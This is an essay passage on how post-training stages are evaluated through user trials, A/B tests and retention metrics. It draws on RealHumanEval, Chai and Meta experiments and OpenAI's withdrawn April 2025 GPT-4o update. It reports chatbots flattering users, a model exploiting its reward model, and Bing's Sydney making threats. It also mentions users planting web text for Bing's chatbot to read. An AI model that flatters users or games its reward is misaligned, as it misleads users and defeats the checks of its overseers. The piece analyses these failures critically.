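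The prompts may explain part of the difference between tasks. In the quiz and the crossword, the model received only what the user typed. In the conversations, the summaries and the metaphors, Lee and colleagues put worked examples before the user's text. Such examples help a base model more than a tuned one, which would shrink the gain from tuning in the metaphor task, where Davinci's users needed the least time and accepted the most suggestions. The tasks differ in many other ways, so HALIE can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the task.

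### Programmers and the limits of small trials

Later experiments tested stronger models but followed the training stages less closely. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no help, while others had either suggestions that appeared as they typed or a chat window. Both kinds of help used Meta's Code Llama, at 7 or 34 billion parameters, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o was tested only in the chat window. The models didn't receive the task description unless the programmer typed it in, as in real work, where only the programmer knows what the program is for. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

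Programmers without help averaged 400 seconds per task. The table compares them with programmers who had access to each of the three models in both forms.

| | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 34B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved per task | −10 seconds | 64 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Typing suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies from which programmers copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
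| Programmers' rating of helpfulness, out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

The models with better benchmark scores saved more time, but not in proportion. Among the chat versions, the larger Code Llama scored 19 percent higher than the smaller one on HumanEval, the set of programming tests, and its users were 23 percent faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85 percent higher than the larger Code Llama, but its users were only 8 percent faster, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11 percent slower to 25 percent faster. GPT-4o did not significantly improve on GPT-3.5, although Mozannar and colleagues tested it later, so they did not randomly assign people to it along with the other models. No model significantly increased how many tasks people completed in the 35 minutes.

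One reason for the mismatch may be the type of problem in the benchmark. HumanEval consists of short algorithmic puzzles. Programmers with a model took 11 percent longer than those without one on tasks of that type, but they were 26 percent faster at rearranging data and 17 percent faster at changing existing code. A training stage could therefore raise the HumanEval score while leaving most of the time savings unchanged, or save time on data work without raising the score.

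Programmers' preferences were a worse guide than the benchmark to how much time a model saved. The larger Code Llama saved an average of 64 seconds per task, but programmers accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful than the smaller one, which saved no time. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, compared with five for the other models. The suggestions they accepted from it stayed in the code longer than those from the smaller model, which fits the time savings better than the acceptance rate does.

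The experiment comes close to comparing training stages, but it also changes the interface. The typing suggestions came from models that continue text, including the Code Llama base models, and the chat replies came from versions tuned for conversation. Programmers rated the chat versions as much more helpful, but performed fairly similarly with both. That could mean that tuning improves people's opinion of a model more than their results, or that people prefer a chat window to suggestions that interrupt their typing. Telling these apart would require putting a base model and its tuned version behind the same interface, as Lee and colleagues did.

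Adding a comparison between an SFT model and its RLHF version would require many more people. Completion times in the study had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. Suppose that this is also the spread between participants, and that preference training saves 30 seconds a task. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 153² / 30² ≈ 408

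programmers, so about 816 in total. RealHumanEval had between 25 and 35 for each version of a model. A group of 30 could reliably detect only a difference of about 110 seconds, more than any of these models saved over having no help at all. Researchers can reduce the number by having every participant work with both versions, but people then get better at the tasks as they go, so the order has to vary at random. Preference tests avoid this cost because a rater can compare two answers in a minute or two.

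## Usage, ratings and retention in deployed chatbots

A company with a popular chatbot can easily find the hundreds of participants that such trials need. It can serve two versions of a model to thousands of people and record what they do next, in real use and on questions they care about. But the company usually sees only whether users came back, and has to guess whether the answers helped them.

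### What companies count

The most direct signal is a rating. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart to a reply, but few people do either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of the Meta assistant's messages get a heart. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, where people often use them to say a warm goodbye, so they show little about how well the model answers a question about tax.

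Companies have more data on users' behaviour than on their ratings, because every user produces behavioural data. They track messages per conversation, how often people ask the model to try again, and retention. Day-30 retention, for example, is the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. All of these measures are ambiguous. A baker asking for help with bread may send ten messages because the conversation is absorbing or because the first nine answers were useless. If the bread then turns out well, the baker may have no reason to return for a month.

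In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and keeps them there, so a difference in return visits can only come from the versions or from chance. The test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions. One test of a digital salesperson on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping platform, had almost two million participants. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), the technical report on the system, attributes the result to the system as a whole because the model, the software around it and the routing of requests had all changed together. More participants would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the effects of these changes.

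To credit RLHF with a gain, a company would have to serve one group of users the SFT model and another group the same model after RLHF, with everything else equal. Both models would need to reply at the same speed and use the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. When Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional companions, delayed its replies by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI improves Ash, its mental health chatbot, by testing rewritten system prompts on live users, with day-1 retention as the main measure.

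### Why ChatGPT's growth has no shares

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million weekly users in November 2025. That figure can't show how much any one training stage contributed, and neither can ChatGPT's early success, which Habryka cited in his argument with Christiano. Nobody randomly assigned people to versions of ChatGPT with and without RLHF. At launch, OpenAI changed the model, its training on dialogue, the interface and the price at the same time, and press coverage followed within days. It has since replaced the underlying model several times and added features such as memory and voice. If ChatGPT needed both a low price and good answers to draw its audience, nearly all of that audience could be credited to either one.

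Even a perfect A/B test inside ChatGPT would miss RLHF's effect on how many people sign up, because it would measure only the effect on people who already have. Suppose RLHF produces replies that people like to share, and a friend who sees one signs up. The company would assign the friend to either version with equal probability, so such sign-ups would add as many users, on average, to the group without RLHF as to the group with it.

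### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure. That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes in unusual detail how a model passes its tests.

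For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the later training stages separately, then combines the promising ones. The candidates for the April update involved user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them changed the reinforcement learning stage, which already combined several reward signals with different weights, by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

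A small change in the weight given to each reward signal can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. With 20 percent of the weight on thumbs, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. With 40 percent, it trails by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

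The update did well on most of the tests. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers before any user sees them, generally looked good. In the A/B test, ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a handful of versions reached A/B testing, including one known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, but gave no figures. OpenAI's account leaves this out.

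After talking to the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to flatter and to prolong the conversation. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave its good metrics more weight than these few people's concerns.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The restored version was not a clean baseline either, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

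In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the model OpenAI withdrew did better in A/B testing on daily returns as well as on thumbs-up ratings. Many people consider a return visit the stronger test of the two because it takes more effort. Laboratory participants had also been more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them. There is no public evidence that most users disliked the update. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and OpenAI based its decision on a judgment about what was good for users, which click counts could not have provided.

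The episode shows that the parts of a training stage can interact. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the harm. Adding up the separate gains would have predicted a better model. The episode doesn't show how much preference training adds, because both versions had been through SFT and reinforcement learning.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes about post-training, thought the thumbs signal had probably been too easy to over-optimise. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI had set out to hook its users, writing that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading laboratories were not thinking about retention at all. This is compatible with the Times's reporting, because return visits can still shape the product if somebody else uses them to choose among the trainers' candidates.

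### Experiments on return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from Chai Research, reports the best-known experiment linking human feedback to retention. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels. They then trained small reward models on records from Chai's app, without hired raters. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to send.

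The team compared three reward models with no reward model over thirty days, using separate groups of new users. Each group in the retention tests had at least 10,000 people. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
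|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1 ± 4.4% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7 ± 4.5% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3 ± 4.5% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so session length is a poor stand-in for return visits, even on an app meant to entertain. The paper's abstract attributes the retention gain to conversations up to 70 percent longer, but in the group with the best retention they were 17 percent longer.

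All of these are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the rates behind them. If 10 percent of users normally remained after thirty days, a 30 percent improvement would raise that to 13 percent. The preprint also has placeholders where some numbers belong. More important for comparing training stages, Chai never retrained the chatbot on the reward. Choosing the best of four replies approximates preference training but takes four times as much computing per message. The experiment measures the value of a preference signal but doesn't show how much of that value PPO or DPO would have captured.

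A shorter test by the same team comes close to the four-model design. It crossed two fine-tuned versions of GPT-J, Chai's own and a public one called Pygmalion, with the presence or absence of a reward model. Relative to Chai's version alone, Pygmalion raised conversation length by 16.4 percent, the reward model raised it by 36.9 percent, and the two together raised it by 54.3 percent. The separate gains add up to 53.3 percent, so the order in which they are credited makes little difference, unlike in the statistical model Fisher-R1. Both versions were fine-tuned, so the 16.4 percent reflects better fine-tuning data, not fine-tuning itself. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length in this test, which had ranked their reward models differently from retention.

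Meta's experiment with hearts isolates a smaller change more cleanly. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on a reward model that predicts hearts. All three also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the highest by 28 percent. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4 and 16 percent respectively.

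Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent at the highest weight on the hearts reward, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Average length stayed within 2 percent, so longer answers don't explain the extra hearts. Because the versions were otherwise identical, we can credit the extra hearts and goodbyes to the added reward. But all three versions had reinforcement learning, so the test measures the effect of only one part of that stage.

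The experiment also did not measure return visits. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because, in a regression, users whose share of replies with hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. Happy users may simply do both. And even if hearts caused people to return, the rate in the test rose from 0.1 to 0.128 percent of replies. By the regression's own formula, a rise of 0.028 points would increase the odds of returning by

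1.08^(0.028/10) − 1 ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02 percent, which no realistic A/B test could detect. A 28 percent gain in a rare reaction can be worth almost nothing in retention.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight successive models for Meta's companion characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, comparing each with its predecessor in seven-day A/B tests between 2024 and 2025. Breadth, a measure close to retention, was the share of days in the week on which a user was active, averaged over users. Depth was the amount of use per active user. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4 percent in depth.

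Depth, the number of messages per active user, can mislead because the model affects who counts as active. Suppose 100 users send ten messages each, and a better model brings back ten more people who send two each. Depth falls from 10 to 9.3 (1,020/110), although nobody used the chatbot less.

These gains can't be divided among the stages, because each new version repeated SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with new data. The team did run some narrower tests, and switched from an online form of DPO to GRPO in the reinforcement learning stage because GRPO gave better engagement. Version 12 failed even though Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. With live users, breadth rose by 0.05 percent and depth fell by 2.9 percent. On prompts from Meta's internal testers,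 version 12 had won only 43.7 percent of comparisons. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward model.

In the most recent experiment, described in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 behaviours of people using the chatbot Ash, such as expressing an insight, complaining or returning within some number of days. They combined 26 of the predictions into one score, found the chatbot's weakest replies, and paired better and worse alternatives for preference training. For three weeks, about 6,700 users had the resulting chatbot and about as many had the existing one. Day-1 retention was 2.15 percentage points higher with the new model, and day-7 retention was 2.60 points higher.

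The gain is unlikely to be luck. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 6,700 can be at most

√(2 × 0.25 / 6,700) = 0.86 points

so the two gains are at least 2.5 and 3 standard errors from zero. Its source is less clear. The company does not disclose the base model of the new version, and the paper doesn't establish that the chatbot in service was the same model without the preference training.

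Zhu and colleagues used simulated users to compare training stages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same preference data with several methods and had another model predict retention from the simulated conversations. SFT on the winning replies raised predicted retention by 0.6 points, and DPO raised it by 5.7. The 2023 argument lacked this kind of direct comparison between imitation and preference training, but the researchers trust their simulation only to rank the methods, not to measure the gaps between them. The simulation also matched live use only partly, since simulated users agreed with the trained models less often than before training, while users in the live test agreed more often.

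The simulations give another reason to doubt retention as a measure of usefulness. Rewarding the chatbot only for the user's agreement produced 95 percent of the retention gain predicted for the full score, but simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. On a mental health service, a flattering chatbot could therefore match a balanced one on return visits while serving people worse.

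Public figures comparing ChatGPT's models are much more limited. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people, some of whom protested because they found its successor cold. That figure covers a devoted minority after OpenAI had made a newer model the default, and doesn't measure how often the average user of either model returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo included a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. His message can't isolate the effect of preference training, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and he said the company was also facing its strongest competition yet.

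### Sydney and the cost of rare failures

Average scores and return rates can both miss the handful of terrible conversations that a company fears most. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. In long conversations it made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

Habryka saw this as new evidence in his dispute with Christiano. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had guessed from the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot that it had supervised training on dialogues but no RLHF. If so, Microsoft had built roughly the product that Christiano thought would have done nearly as well as ChatGPT, and Habryka considered it commercially unusable. Hostile users had been provoking ChatGPT for months with much milder consequences. Another participant guessed that RLHF helps modestly with good answers and more with preventing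 bad ones, and that bad answers weigh heavily in release decisions.

The logic is sound whatever the facts about Sydney. If an ordinary conversation is worth b to the company, and a scandalous one happens with probability p and costs c, the average value of a conversation is

b − p · c

Suppose an ordinary conversation has an average benefit b of 1 with the SFT model and 1.05 with the RLHF model. Suppose also that the SFT model fails once in 10,000 conversations, the RLHF model fails once in 100,000, and each failure does 10,000 units of harm on the same scale as b. The average value per conversation is then 1 − 1 = 0 for the SFT model and 1.05 − 0.1 = 0.95 for the RLHF model. An evaluation of ordinary answers would find only a 5 percent difference between them.

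A preference test would be very unlikely to reveal a difference in rare failures. If the model fails in one conversation in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure. To show that a training stage had halved that rate, with the usual 80 percent power, they would need about 470,000 conversations with each version of the model. Testers need fewer if they deliberately provoke the model, but they must then estimate how often real users do the same to work out the failure rate in ordinary use.

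The evidence about Sydney is weaker than the reasoning based on it. A commenter who accepted Branwen's guess replied that Microsoft must have trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. On this view, Sydney's behavior was the result of careless supervised training. Another commenter pointed out that Bing's chatbot read web pages and that users were planting text for it to find, which ChatGPT's users could not do.

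In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Sydney had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Sydney and ChatGPT therefore had different base models, which makes the comparison between them weaker evidence about RLHF than it seemed in February. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has described the tuning of that early version in enough detail to confirm Branwen's guess. Microsoft first addressed the strange behaviour without further training, by limiting conversations to five exchanges, because the behaviour mostly appeared in long ones.

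The GPT-4o update suggests that preference training can cause rare failures as well as prevent them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, though these cases can't be attributed to one update, let alone one stage of training. Later that year OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. An A/B test with 10,000 people per group would include about seven such users in each, and if a new model led them to talk to it every day, they would count as retained users.
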